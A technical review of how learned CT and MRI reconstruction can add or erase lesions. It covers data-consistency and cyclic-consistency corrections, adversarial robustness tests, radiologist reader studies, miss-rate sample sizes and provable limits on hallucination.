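| Worst-case noise in an unrolled network | SMUG | About 1.3 times that of min-max training in one comparison, less in another | PSNR lower by 0.05 to 0.2 decibels | Averaging can blur fine structure; not tested on lesions |
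| Any bounded noise, when a proof is essential | FIRENET | No training on example images | Depends on how well the images meet the sparsity condition | Lesions with almost no trace fall outside any useful guarantee |
| Changed k-space sampling | Training on worst-case sampling patterns | One extra gradient calculation on about half the examples | Between 0.3 decibels lower and no change | Not tested on lesions |

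## Correcting a reconstruction with the measured data

A program can also correct each image a trained network produces without changing the network. The correction requires the patient's measurements and the operator $A$, but no reference image. Huang and colleagues developed such a method for CT in 2019 and 2020. Saberi and colleagues developed one for MRI, which they revised in June 2026 for the International Conference on Machine Learning.

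### Data-consistent reconstruction in CT

A U-Net that cleans up an FBP image never compares its output with the measured projections. *Data Consistent Artifact Reduction for Limited Angle Tomography with Deep Learning Prior* therefore adds a conventional reconstruction after the network. This step keeps the measured projections unchanged and uses the network only to fill in the missing ones. In 2020, Huang and colleagues extended the method to scans with too few views or too narrow a detector.

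Let $y_m$ be the measured projections, and let $A_m$ and $A_u$ be the parts of the scanner model for the measured and unmeasured rays. The method has three steps:

1. The U-Net removes the artefacts from the FBP image, which gives an image $x_U$.
2. The program calculates the projections that $x_U$ would produce along the unmeasured rays, $\hat{y}_u = A_u x_U$. For a scan from 30° to 150°, this fills in the rest of a 210° scan.
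3. Starting from $x_U$, an iterative method looks for an image $x$ with low total variation that satisfies

$$\|A_m x - y_m\| < e_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \|A_u x - \hat{y}_u\| < e_2$$

The third step uses a reweighted form of TV, which divides each brightness jump by 5 HU plus the jump's size in the previous round. Large edges then add little more to the penalty than small ones, so the method is less likely to flatten them.

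In each round, the program compares the current image with the projections ray by ray. It ignores differences up to the tolerance and subtracts the tolerance from larger ones. With a tolerance of 0.05, a difference of 0.04 causes no change and a difference of 0.08 counts as 0.03. The program spreads the remaining differences back along their rays, sets negative attenuation values to zero and then takes ten small steps to lower the TV. The 2019 experiments used 50 rounds and the 2020 experiments used ten.

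#### What the two tolerances do

The tolerance $e_1$ allows for noise in the measured projections. Huang and colleagues tested several values on truncated scans with an exposure of 10⁵ photons. At 0.005, some noise remained in the image, and at 0.5, fine structures disappeared. They chose 0.05, which is about the noise in a single ray through 280 mm of water.

This tolerance is larger than the signal of many lesions. A lesion 20 mm across with a contrast of 20 HU adds 0.008 to a ray's value. The program can still recover the lesion because noise pushes many rays past the tolerance. Through 300 mm of water, noise alone does this for about 43% of rays, and a lesion missing from the reconstruction shifts the differences slightly in one direction. On average, the correction to each ray then contains about 43% of the lesion's signal, and these corrections add up over many rays. In noise-free data,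 the same tolerance would hide the lesion completely, so the 2020 experiments used a tolerance of 0.005 for such data.

The tolerance $e_2$ allows for errors in the network's image. At 0.1, a visible boundary appeared at the edge of the field of view, where the simulated projections did not join smoothly with the measured ones. Huang and colleagues chose 0.5, which corresponds to 25 mm of water. Raising it to 5, or 250 mm of water, made no significant visible difference, although a tolerance that large hardly constrains the image. The network therefore probably influences the missing part mostly through the starting image, which changes only slowly over the ten rounds where no measured rays constrain it.

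#### Results for limited-angle scans

The 2019 tests used simulated 120° scans of 17 patients from the AAPM challenge. For each patient, the researchers trained a U-Net on the other 16. Correction lowered the average error by more than 10% without noise and by more than 24% with Poisson noise, even though the researchers had trained the networks for the noisy tests on equally noisy data. In one noise-free slice, the error was 328 HU for FBP, 138 HU for TV, 105 HU for the U-Net and 88 HU after correction.

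In another slice, the U-Net produced two large dark holes where the FBP image was not dark. The correction filled them in, but *Data Consistent Artifact Reduction for Limited Angle Tomography with Deep Learning Prior* reports that some darkness remained. This is expected because a 120° scan covers two-thirds of the frequency plane, so correcting only the measured part of a round hole leaves its centre about a third as dark as before. TV may then reduce the remaining darkness. With noisy data, the U-Net smoothed away several small cavities, and the correction restored most of them.

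In a noisy 150° scan from the 2020 paper, the U-Net restored the body outline but almost erased a lesion. TV alone showed the lesion but only partly restored the top of the body. The corrected image showed both the lesion and the body outline. Since TV does not learn about lesions from training data, its image is good evidence that the measurements contained enough information to show this one. However, the example is a single slice.

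#### Results for truncated scans

In truncated CT, the detector is too narrow for the patient. The scanner misses the outermost rays at every angle but measures all the rays through the central field of view. The table shows the average error for 17 patients with Poisson noise, as Huang and colleagues report it:

| Method | Error inside the field of view | Error over the whole image |
|---|---|---|
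| TV | 38 HU | 135 HU |
| U-Net | 55 HU | 106 HU |
| Data-consistent reconstruction | 23 HU | 78 HU |

The combination adds less than the drop from 55 to 23 HU suggests. Inside the field of view, TV alone was more accurate than the U-Net for 14 of the 17 patients, and for four patients the combined method beat TV by only 2 HU. The network helped mainly outside the field of view, where TV left much of the anatomy missing.

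The U-Net added false liver lesions to two noise-free slices. Huang and colleagues considered one realistic enough to mislead a radiologist, but both disappeared after correction. Such lesions are easier to correct in truncated CT because the scanner measures every ray that crosses them inside the field of view. The same lesion would be harder to remove from a limited-angle image if its edges lay mostly in the missing directions.

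The papers do not count how many lesions the correction restored, removed or left unchanged across all patients. Both used simulated projections, so the correction had an accurate scanner model. With a real scanner, the correction would treat a geometric error in $A_m$ as an error in the image and change the reconstructed anatomy to compensate. Neither paper tested worst-case measurement noise. The correction treats the measured projections as correct to within $e_1$, so it cannot detect a harmful perturbation already in them.

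### Cyclic measurement consistency in MRI

An unrolled MRI network already compares its image with the measurements, often in its last step. Its output therefore agrees with the k-space lines that the scanner sampled, even when a perturbation has ruined the image. In knee tests, Saberi and colleagues found that the perturbation changed the output far more at the lines the scanner had skipped than at the sampled ones.

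They support this with a theorem that the change at the sampled positions is at most a constant times the size of the perturbation. The theorem gives an upper limit there but does not itself prove that the damage elsewhere is large. Its constant also includes the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}$$

where $s$ is the largest singular value of the operator for the skipped positions. With a single coil, $s = 1$ and the limit is infinite. With several coils it can be finite but very large, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

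#### The steps of the cycle

The method checks whether the network would give the same answer if the scanner had sampled other lines. It repeats these steps:

1. Reconstruct an image from the measurements.
2. Use this image to simulate new scans with different sampling patterns. At 4× acceleration with regularly spaced lines, the program shifts the pattern by one, two and three lines. It keeps the 24 central lines and the coil maps, and adds a little noise to match the original scan.
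3. Reconstruct each simulated scan with the same network.
4. From each new image, calculate the k-space values at the lines that the scanner originally sampled, and compare them with the measurements.
5. Calculate how the average mismatch depends on the network's input, and change the input slightly to reduce it.
6. If any pixel of the zero-filled input has changed by more than a limit $\varepsilon$, set the change back to that limit.

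The cycle stops when the mismatch no longer falls, and the network then reconstructs the corrected input. If $r$ is the correction, $y_r$ the corrected measurements and $n_k$ the added noise, the search minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|y_r - A f_k\big(A_k f(y_r)+n_k\big)\big\| \quad\text{with}\quad \|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $A_k$ simulates a scan with the $k$-th new pattern, and $f_k$ is the same network reconstructing data sampled with that pattern. At 4× acceleration, $K = 3$.

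For an unperturbed scan, a well-trained network should produce nearly the same image from all the patterns. After an attack, the simulated scans include damaged lines, so the second reconstruction no longer predicts the original measurements. The correction reduces this mismatch with the same kind of gradient search as the attack, but in the opposite direction.

The mismatch can also reveal an attack. Saberi and colleagues subtract the mismatch after the first reconstruction from the mismatch after the second. In their tests, a threshold on this difference separated perturbed from unperturbed scans, but it had to be set separately for knees and brains.

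#### Results under attack

The experiments used multi-coil fastMRI scans of knees and brains at 4×. The main network was a MoDL with ten steps. The attacks changed each pixel of the zero-filled image by up to 1% or 2% of the brightness range. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for the knee scans, with min-max training and SMUG both trained for the 1% limit:

| Defence | 1% limit | 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
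| None | 16.3 | – |
| SMUG | 28.2 | 21.9 |
| Min-max training | 34.0 | 30.9 |
| Cyclic correction | 35.1 | 33.3 |
| Min-max training and cyclic correction | 36.6 | 33.4 |

The correction kept more of its benefit at the higher attack limit because its own limit can be raised without retraining. It also worked when Saberi and colleagues did not give the program the strength or type of attack. The program then started with a limit of 4% and lowered it until the mismatch stabilised. For attacks at 1%, this gave 34.7 decibels, compared with 35.1 when the program had that information.

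Retraining was slightly better in one setting, with randomly spaced k-space lines, where min-max training reached 32.2 decibels and the correction reached 31.8. Combining the two reached 34.1. Simpler treatments of the input did much worse on the regularly sampled knee scans. JPEG compression and TV smoothing left the PSNR at about 16 to 17 decibels, and averaging 50 reconstructions with added noise raised it to 30.7 but blurred the image.

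The benefit varied between networks:

| Network | PSNR under attack | PSNR after correction |
|---|---|---|
| XPDNet | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Recurrent Inference Machine | 19.6 | 34.8 |
| E2E-VarNet | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Recurrent VarNet | 22.3 | 29.2 |

Electrical disturbances can create isolated spikes in k-space, which appear as a herringbone pattern of stripes across the image. In their conference slides, Saberi and colleagues name fluctuating gradient power and poor room shielding as causes. They simulated the problem by adding 25 spikes, each up to 6% of the largest measured value, and used a gradient search to choose the spikes' strengths to make them as damaging as possible. The zero-filled image looked unchanged, but the network's output had stripes. After correction, the PSNR was 33.2 decibels. Because the spikes were chosen to do damage, the test does not show how often real spikes cause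 such stripes.

#### Attackers who know about the correction

Saberi and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, on 75 knee slices. They calculated gradients through up to 100 steps of the correction and gave the attacker the exact noise used in the simulated scans. After full correction, the PSNR was 34.7 decibels under the ordinary attack and 34.0 decibels under the strongest adaptive attack.

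Stopping the correction early was less safe. Against an attack designed for ten steps, a ten-step correction reached a PSNR of only 29.5 dB, while continuing until the mismatch with the measured data levelled off raised it to 34.3 dB. Full correction of the adaptive attacks took 100 to 119 steps on average.

The adaptive attack's objective is questionable because it rewarded damage to the uncorrected image plus five times the mismatch that remained after correction. It therefore favoured perturbations that leave a large mismatch in the cycle. A more dangerous perturbation might produce a wrong image with little mismatch. Maximising the error of the final, corrected image would test for this directly. Saberi and colleagues argue that a small mismatch implies a good reconstruction of the skipped lines, but this holds only if the network does not repeat the same error on the simulated scans.

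#### Running time and other limits

The correction took 6.8 minutes and 21.3 GB of memory per image, compared with 2.4 seconds and 0.7 GB for a network with min-max training. Correcting a knee volume of 36 slices therefore takes about four hours. The min-max training itself takes as long as correcting about 180 images. On unperturbed scans, the correction effectively stops after one step, so it takes much less time and does not reduce image quality.

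The correction can at best recover the image that the network would have produced from clean data. When Saberi and colleagues tested it on a MoDL network trained for one pass through the data, it raised PSNR under attack from 18.0 to 30.2 decibels, well short of the fully trained network's 35.1. If a network erases a lesion from a clean scan, undoing a perturbation will not bring the lesion back. The method also does not extend naturally to a plain U-Net, because nothing keeps a U-Net's output close to the measurements.

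The correction may also remove a real feature. A 320-line scan that samples the 24 central lines and every fourth of the others covers about 31% of k-space, so a one-pixel spot has about 31% of its true contrast in the zero-filled image. With a limit of 1%, the correction could remove a spot whose true contrast is up to about 3% of the brightness range. With the blind method's starting limit of 4%, that rises to about 13%. The correction would remove the spot only if doing so improved the agreement. The tests do not rule this out, because they measured whole-image quality.

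### What agreement with the data can detect

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) divides an image into two parts. The measurement component contains the patterns that the scan records strongly enough to recover stably. The null component contains the rest, which the scan records too faintly to use or not at all. A reconstruction method can calculate the measurement component from the data but has to supply the null component from prior knowledge.

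If a reconstruction differs from the true image by $d$, the mismatch with the measurements is

$$A(x+d) - y = Ad - e$$

where $e$ is the measurement noise. A comparison with the data therefore reveals an error only through its trace $Ad$, and only if the trace stands out from the noise.

How the program compares the reconstruction with the measured data also matters. At 4× acceleration, the trace of the sharp ten-pixel lesion is about 0.6% of the measurements' norm. If the noise is 2% and a U-Net erases the lesion but makes no other error, the total mismatch rises from 2% to about 2.09%. This increase is easy to miss unless the noise level is known very precisely.

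Turning the mismatch into a zero-filled image makes the lesion much easier to find. The lesion keeps about 38% of its contrast there, while the noise in each pixel is only about 2% of the image's root-mean-square brightness. The lesion must also stand out from the network's other errors, which appear in the same mismatch image. If an unrolled network enforces agreement with the measured data in its last step, the mismatch image will be nearly empty whether or not the reconstruction is correct.

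#### A lesion that passes both checks

The four-pixel row shows how a missing lesion can pass both checks. Suppose a noise-free scan records the weights of the uniform pattern and the first coarse wave but skips the other two. The healthy row, (2, 2, 2, 2), and the row of a patient with a lesion, (2, 3, 2, 1), both give the measurements (4, 0). The network sets every unrecorded weight to zero, so it returns the healthy row for both patients.

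For the patient with the lesion, the wrong image fits the measured data exactly. Data-consistent reconstruction takes the two missing weights from the network's image, where both are zero. The healthy row is completely flat, so the TV step doesn't change it.

Cyclic consistency does not help either. It simulates a scan of the network's image, which no longer contains the lesion. Recording the uniform pattern and the second coarse wave in this scan gives (4, 0), from which the network again returns (2, 2, 2, 2). This image predicts the original measurements exactly, so the mismatch is zero.

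A false structure can pass in the same way. If another network returns (2, 3, 2, 1) for a healthy patient, the simulated scan records the false structure as if it were real and gives the second coarse wave a weight of 1.41. A network that keeps this value returns the same false row. In data-consistent reconstruction, the TV step could reduce the weight to 0.91 if $e_2$ is 0.5, but part of the false structure would remain.

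#### Lesions in real scans

Real lesions are rarely completely invisible to the scan. Iagaru and colleagues took details from some brain images and pasted them into others, keeping only the parts that hardly changed the measurements. A U-Net's reconstructions generally left out the pasted details. One of the details was a mass that noticeably changed the measurements. After they removed the part responsible for that change, the pasted version looked very different from the original mass.

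The experiment confirms that undetectable details can be lost, but also suggests that checking against the measured data would catch some real masses. Iagaru and colleagues show that, for a linear scanner model, a consistency check can detect a transferred detail if the detail has a distinguishable component in the measurements. Details that leave only a very weak trace are the dangerous cases, as in the detail-transfer theorem of Gottschling and colleagues. In the low-dose CT attacks by Gandikota and colleagues, the altered lung nodules also agreed with the measurements about as well as the unaltered ones.

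#### Stricter agreement

A network can be designed so that its output is always consistent with the measurements. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) describes a null-space method that lets the network change only the parts of the image that the data leave undetermined. This also prevents the network from removing noise from the measured part, so that noise must be handled separately. The paper concludes that none of the methods it discusses prevents hallucinations completely.

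*Guidance-Coupled Nullspace Drifting for One-Step Medical Image Reconstruction* (2026) applies the same restriction to a one-step reconstruction method. The paper warns that changes within the null space can still make the image less accurate, even though the image continues to match the measurements.

Strict agreement with the measurements can also do harm when they contain faults. Shi and colleagues compared diffusion methods on an industrial CT scan with 80 views, noise and ring artefacts (circular marks caused by detector errors). ReSample, which repeatedly optimises the fit to the data, had the smallest share of its image in the null space. DPS, which follows the data more loosely, had a larger share. ReSample suppressed the rings but introduced new structured distortions, possibly because it spread the inconsistencies in the data across the image.

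An image can have a small null-space share and still be inaccurate, because the true image has a null-space part too. In the four-pixel scan, the correct row for the patient with the lesion has a null-space part, while the network's wrong row has none. Measuring the second coarse wave would distinguish the two patients, giving 1.41 for the one with the lesion and 0 for the healthy one.

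## Checking that clinically relevant features survive

A reconstruction can match the measurements and still lack a lesion, so a hospital that wants to use a network also has to compare the network's images with those from complete scans. The most direct evidence comes from studies in which radiologists read both, but few are large enough to reveal that a network occasionally omits a lesion.

### What radiologists found in the fastMRI challenges

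The 2019 challenge used knee scans. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll et al., 2020) describes how seven radiologists compared images from complete scans with the four entries that had the highest SSIM in each track. At 4× acceleration, the four entries had SSIMs of 0.927 or 0.928, but none showed a small osteophyte, a bony outgrowth beneath the cartilage. At 8×, a meniscal tear was hard to see in all four.

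The radiologists still gave the 4× entries average scores of 1.9 to 2.0 for diagnostic confidence, on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). They rated the general quality of the images and did not make a diagnosis from each one. Their preferences also differed widely, with three of the seven placing the lowest-ranked 4× entry first and the other four placing it last.

Knoll and colleagues point out that any reconstruction method might have lost the osteophyte at that acceleration. A TV reconstruction of the same data would have been a useful control. Encouragingly, they also report that artefacts from a metal implant did not disrupt any of the leading 8× networks.

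For the 2020 challenge, the organisers switched to brain scans and asked six radiologists to rank the images by how well they showed the pathology. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that the radiologists often saw little difference between the three best entries at 4× acceleration. Several radiologists rejected all the 8× images, even though the organisers had favoured cases with more obvious abnormalities for that track.

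Several radiologists also rejected all the images in a third track, where networks trained on Siemens scans had to reconstruct GE and Philips scans at 4×. Part of the problem was that GE scanners automatically discard extra samples along each k-space line that Siemens and Philips scanners keep. Unless developers adjusted for this, a network's SSIM could fall by 0.1 to 0.4.

Some entries added false anatomy. One 4× network produced a nonexistent blood vessel, possibly because of surgical staples nearby. An 8× network added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Others turned an abnormality into what looked like a normal fold or vessel, which is particularly dangerous because it gives the reader no reason to look again. These images had high SSIM scores.

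SSIM was nevertheless good at picking the best of the three finalists. In 16 of 18 cases, the network with the highest score also had the best average rank from the radiologists. However, having the highest score does not show that a network is safe.

### Reader studies of accelerated MRI

An interchangeability study estimates how often a change of method would change the diagnosis. In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T* (2020), Recht, Zbontar and colleagues had six readers look for knee injuries in standard and accelerated images of 108 patients. Switching methods would produce conflicting opinions at most 4% of the time for any feature evaluated. All six readers preferred the accelerated images.

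The net acceleration in this study was 3.49×, although it is often cited as evidence for 4×. The hospital's standard scan was already accelerated twofold, so the gain over normal practice was a factor of 1.88. Recht and colleagues also simulated the faster scan by deleting data. A later study, *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI*, tested 170 participants with a scanner that actually collected less data. This almost halved the scan time, and six readers found abnormalities equally well in the accelerated and standard images.

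Agreement tends to be weaker for subtle findings. *Feasibility of an accelerated 2D-multi-contrast knee MRI protocol using deep-learning image reconstruction* compared three radiologists' readings for 60 participants. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.92 and 1.00 for internal knee injuries, but as low as 0.58 for cartilage defects. Some of that disagreement comes from the readers rather than the reconstruction.

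Claims for higher acceleration have less evidence. *Diagnostic interchangeability of deep convolutional neural networks reconstructed knee MR images* (2020), a preliminary study, concludes that images accelerated sixfold can replace standard ones. Readers graded the quality as acceptable or excellent in 114 of 120 cases, compared with 117 of 120 for unaccelerated images. Muckley and colleagues put the acceleration limit for two-dimensional scans somewhere between 4× and 8×.

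#### Commercial products

*The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) reviewed 93 studies of certified products. Manufacturers supplied the studies on request, so unfavourable results may be missing. Of these studies, 94% covered visual image quality, but only 29% clearly examined small lesions. For products built into the scanner by its manufacturer, only 22% of studies clearly examined them.

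One study that did examine small lesions covered 33 patients with 94 brain metastases. Readers missed five (5.3%) on the accelerated images, mostly ones that were under 4 mm or took up little contrast agent. With so few lesions, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%. The reported sensitivity of 92% is slightly lower than five misses alone would give. Haller and colleagues note that the study used an unusual scan protocol that reduced resolution without saving time, so other protocols may do better.

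They think hallucinations, meaning lesions that the reconstruction either adds or removes, are probably rare at the acceleration levels recommended for clinical use. This is an expert judgement rather than a measured rate, since they also say that hallucinations have been poorly investigated.

Images rated highly for quality can still contain new artefacts. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction product, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained artefacts that the standard ones did not. In two patients, the new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations showed no lesions there, which suggests that radiologists should check unexpected findings on a second sequence.

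*Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (Mandel, Hiremath et al., 2025) combined new scans of 18 healthy volunteers with fastMRI scans that showed various diseases. Scans of healthy volunteers can show whether reconstruction adds structures, but testing whether it erases lesions requires scans of patients who have them.

### Liver lesions in low-dose CT

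Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) give unusually detailed miss rates in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*. They scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases three times with one injection of contrast agent, at the standard radiation dose and at about 54% and 36% of it. They reconstructed each scan with GE's TrueFidelity, a learned method, and with a conventional iterative method. Two radiologists looked for lesions without knowing the dose or method. A third determined which lesions were real, also using each patient's earlier and later scans.

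The table shows the share of lesions up to 20 mm that both readers missed. Subtracting from the published totals gives the figures for the smallest lesions.

| Lesion size | Number | Standard dose, iterative | Standard dose, learned | Medium dose, iterative | Medium dose, learned | Low dose, iterative | Low dose, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 mm | 115 | 10% | 9% | 20% | 14% | 14% | 13% |
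| Over 5 to 10 mm | 169 | 16% | 16% | 42% | 41% | 52% | 47% |
| Up to 5 mm | 64 | 33% | 34% | 50% | 55% | 67% | 75% |
| All | 348 | 17% | 17% | 36% | 35% | 42% | 41% |

The learned method reduced noise by about 40% and raised the contrast-to-noise ratio by 67%, but it did not significantly improve detection at any dose. A hospital that lowered the dose because the images still looked clean would have missed many more small metastases.

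The learned method found slightly fewer lesions of up to 5 mm at all three doses (42, 29 and 16, compared with 43, 32 and 21). Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they still justify a larger study because small lesions are the ones a network is most likely to smooth away.

These figures count a lesion as found if either reader marked it with at least intermediate confidence. With the learned method at the standard dose, each reader alone missed about 28% of the lesions. The scans had complete sets of angles, so the results do not apply to limited-angle CT.

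### Why equal averages can hide erased lesions

At the standard dose, readers found 289 of the 348 liver lesions with each method, but not necessarily the same 289. In principle, up to 59 lesions visible with the iterative method could have vanished with the learned one, while 59 others became visible. McNemar's test, which Njølstad and colleagues used, would not detect this because it compares the number of losses with the number of gains. A safety study should therefore publish both numbers and show the lost lesions.

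Equivalence studies also allow a margin of error. When planning theirs, Njølstad and colleagues expected a detection rate of 95% and allowed a drop of five percentage points. A network that erased one lesion in 50 would lower the rate from 95% to 93.1%, well within that margin.

A radiologist may overlook a lesion that the image shows clearly, so an ordinary reading study cannot distinguish lesions the reader missed from lesions the reconstruction erased. To measure erasure, investigators can show readers the lesion marked on the complete scan and then ask whether it is still visible in the reconstruction. This takes less time and prevents most oversights, but it makes detection look easier than it is in daily work. It therefore complements a blinded study and does not replace one.

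### How many lesions to read

Suppose a network erases a share $p$ of lesions, independently of one another. The probability that a reader finds no erasures among $n$ lesions is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, this probability must be at most 5% when $p$ equals 1%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The reader therefore needs 299 lesions without a single miss. A quick approximation is $3/p$. Each miss raises the number required:

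| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 lesions without a miss. The 2020 challenge showed radiologists six cases per track. Even if an entry had preserved the abnormality in all six, its true miss rate could have been as high as 39%. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* uses scans of 33 patients to examine how well readers recognise tumour left behind after brain surgery. If each patient had one tumour remnant and readers missed none, the study would only rule out miss rates above about 9%.

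A good network can easily fail the smallest test, which requires reading 299 lesions without a miss. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, its chance of passing is only 22%. Study planners should collect enough lesions to allow for a few misses, and should fix the number in advance, because adding lesions until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the calculation.

The lesions must also be reasonably independent. Njølstad and colleagues' patients had 7.9 lesions each on average, and whatever makes a network fail on one lesion may affect the others in the same liver. If the correlation between lesions in one patient is $\rho$ and each patient has $m$ lesions, the number required grows by a factor of

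$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With $m = 7.9$ and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.69, so a test that needs 299 independent lesions would need about 505 correlated ones. The simplest solution is to count one lesion per patient.

The standard fastMRI knee dataset is too small to establish a 1% upper limit on the miss rate for meniscus tears. About 57% of the patients in the fastMRI+ annotations have a marked tear, so the validation set of 199 patients should include roughly 113 with one. If the network preserves all of those tears, the test rules out a miss rate of 2.6% or higher. The training set contains more tears, but they can't be used for this test because the network was trained on them.

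A limit on the miss rate for one kind of lesion does not apply to another. If a set of 300 lesions includes 15 small cartilage defects and none of the 300 is missed, the miss rate for cartilage defects could still be 18%.

### Automated checks

Programs can examine thousands of lesions, and they are most useful for finding cases that a radiologist should inspect.

#### Error in lesion regions

Because whole-image scores barely register a lost lesion, Iagaru and colleagues measure the difference only within a chosen region. A more direct measure is the share of the lesion's contrast that survives:

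$$c = \frac{\text{lesion brightness} - \text{surrounding brightness, in the reconstruction}}{\text{lesion brightness} - \text{surrounding brightness, in the complete scan}}$$

A value of 1 means that the lesion keeps its full contrast, and 0 means that it has disappeared. The lowest values are the ones to report, because an average over many lesions can hide the loss of a few. A network that preserves 98 of 100 lesions perfectly and erases two has an average of 0.98, the same as one that reduces the contrast of all 100 by 2%.

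#### Model observers

A model observer is a program that decides from an image whether a lesion is present at a given place. A simple one multiplies the image by a template of the lesion and adds up the result to get a score $t$. The tester runs it on many reconstructions with and without an inserted lesion and calculates the detectability index

$$d' = \frac{\bar{t}_1-\bar{t}_0}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2)/2}}$$

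where $\bar{t}_1$ and $\bar{t}_0$ are the average scores with and without the lesion, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ their standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, and a $d'$ of 3 to 0.98.

Suppose a network keeps 98% of lesions at a $d'$ of 3 and erases the rest. The area under the ROC curve falls from 0.983 to 0.973, a drop few people would notice. The problem is obvious in the individual scores, because the erased lesions score no higher than healthy tissue.

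Testers of commercial CT reconstruction often use phantoms, which allow repeated scans of the same lesion. In *Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT*, Viry, Monnin and colleagues (2026) studied calcium-based lesions 3 and 5 mm across and scanned phantoms at doses from 0.8 to 15 mGy. In *Optimization of hypovascular liver lesion detectability in dual-energy CT*, Gulizia, Dromain and colleagues (2026) put rings around an abdominal phantom to imitate patients of different sizes. Such tests include real scanner physics, but a network may treat a lesion in a uniform phantom differently from one among blood vessels, so testers also need to insert lesions into patient data.

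Some model observers are neural networks and have weaknesses of their own. In June 2026, researchers reported attacks on a U-Net-based observer that looks for faint objects in CT images of a phantom. Perturbations too small to see made it misclassify up to 75% of the images. A second, optimisation-based attack succeeded about half the time, and adversarial training reduced that to 7% for classification. The study attacked the observer, not a reconstruction network, but it shows that an error may come from the observer. For this reason, and because the knee-lesion classifier found more lesions in reconstructions than in complete scans, testers should check an observer's results against radiologists and a simple template.

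#### Uncertainty maps

Running a diffusion model repeatedly and measuring how much each pixel varies gives an uncertainty map, in which bright areas vary most. The map can draw attention to doubtful structures, but a dark area does not guarantee that the image is correct. If the model has learned that a lesion is implausible, it may omit the lesion in every run, and the map will then show almost no uncertainty there. Iagaru and colleagues warn that hallucinations can also appear in these maps as high-confidence features.

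According to *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, Bhadra and colleagues introduced hallucination maps to show how prior knowledge affects an image. These maps suit laboratory tests rather than everyday scans, because calculating the part of the error that the scan does not record requires the true image.

### Provable limits on hallucinations

Iagaru and colleagues' paper of May 2026 asks how wrong a reconstruction could be, given everything the measurements allow. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of realistic images and $\varepsilon$ the largest possible norm of the noise. The feasible set

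$$F_y = \{x \in \mathcal{M} : \|Ax-y\| < \varepsilon\}$$

contains every realistic image that could have produced the measurements $y$. Its diameter is the largest distance between two of its images, for example one with a lesion and one without.

#### What the bounds mean

When two images give identical measurements, every method is off by at least half the distance between them for one of the two. The worst-case error over the feasible set is therefore at least half the set's diameter, whether the method is TV, a U-Net or a diffusion model. In the four-pixel scan that skips two patterns, the healthy row and the row with the lesion are 1.41 apart, so every method is off by at least 0.71 for one of them.

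The error also has an upper limit. If a method always returns a realistic image that fits the measurements, its error can be no larger than the diameter of the feasible set, because both its output and the true image lie in that set.

A third result, proved by Iagaru and colleagues, concerns methods whose output varies little between runs. If such a method returns only realistic images that fit the data, and its runs differ by less than half the diameter of the feasible set, it must hallucinate some detail for at least one image in that set. A small spread between runs is therefore a warning sign when the data allow very different images.

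The same holds for a method whose output hardly changes under any noise within the limit. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that jittering does not protect against hallucinations. They add that jittering may reduce accuracy, and that this loss could prevent hallucinations, since a blurred compromise contains no realistic false detail.

#### Two ways to assess a scan

The first method works without a reconstruction network. A program simulates the scan for every image in a large collection and keeps the images whose measurements lie within $\varepsilon$ of the patient's. It then finds the two kept images that differ most and shows them to an expert. Half the distance between them is a lower limit on the worst-case error.

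Adding images to the collection can raise this estimate but never lower it. Iagaru and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true diameter as the collection grows, provided the collection eventually covers every kind of realistic image. An estimate may be small only because the collection lacks the right comparison image. If no image in the collection fits the measurements, the method gives no estimate.

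In fastMRI, even the closest pairs among more than 16,500 brain slices with simulated 8× single-coil scans differed by more than noise. So the researchers created 2,000 pairs by replacing the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, with one from another patient, and kept 1,686 after quality checks. The U-Net's worst-case error for each pair was usually larger than half the distance between the two images, but of the same order of magnitude. The full distance was not a reliable upper limit, because two images cannot represent every image that fits the scan.

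The second method tests one detail in one reconstruction $z$. It requires a linear scanner model and has four steps:

1. Check that $z$ looks realistic and agrees with the measurements.
2. Take a detail from another image, such as a cyst, and place it where the doubt lies. To test whether a suspicious structure is real, take a piece of normal tissue instead.
3. Remove the part of the change that would alter the measurements, and blend the rest into $z$.
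4. Inspect the result. If it looks realistic and differs in a way that matters, the scan cannot decide between the two images. If the detail no longer looks like anything real, the data contain evidence about it.

The brain experiments with pasted details used this method. A pasted pineal cyst stayed realistic, so a U-Net could miss such a cyst without contradicting the data.

#### What the user must know

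Both methods need an accurate operator $A$ and a noise limit. Iagaru and colleagues did not know the right noise limit for the fastMRI data, so they had to judge by eye and from the U-Net's behaviour whether a difference could count as noise. The user must also decide which images are realistic, which for a rare tumour may require the same knowledge that the network lacks.

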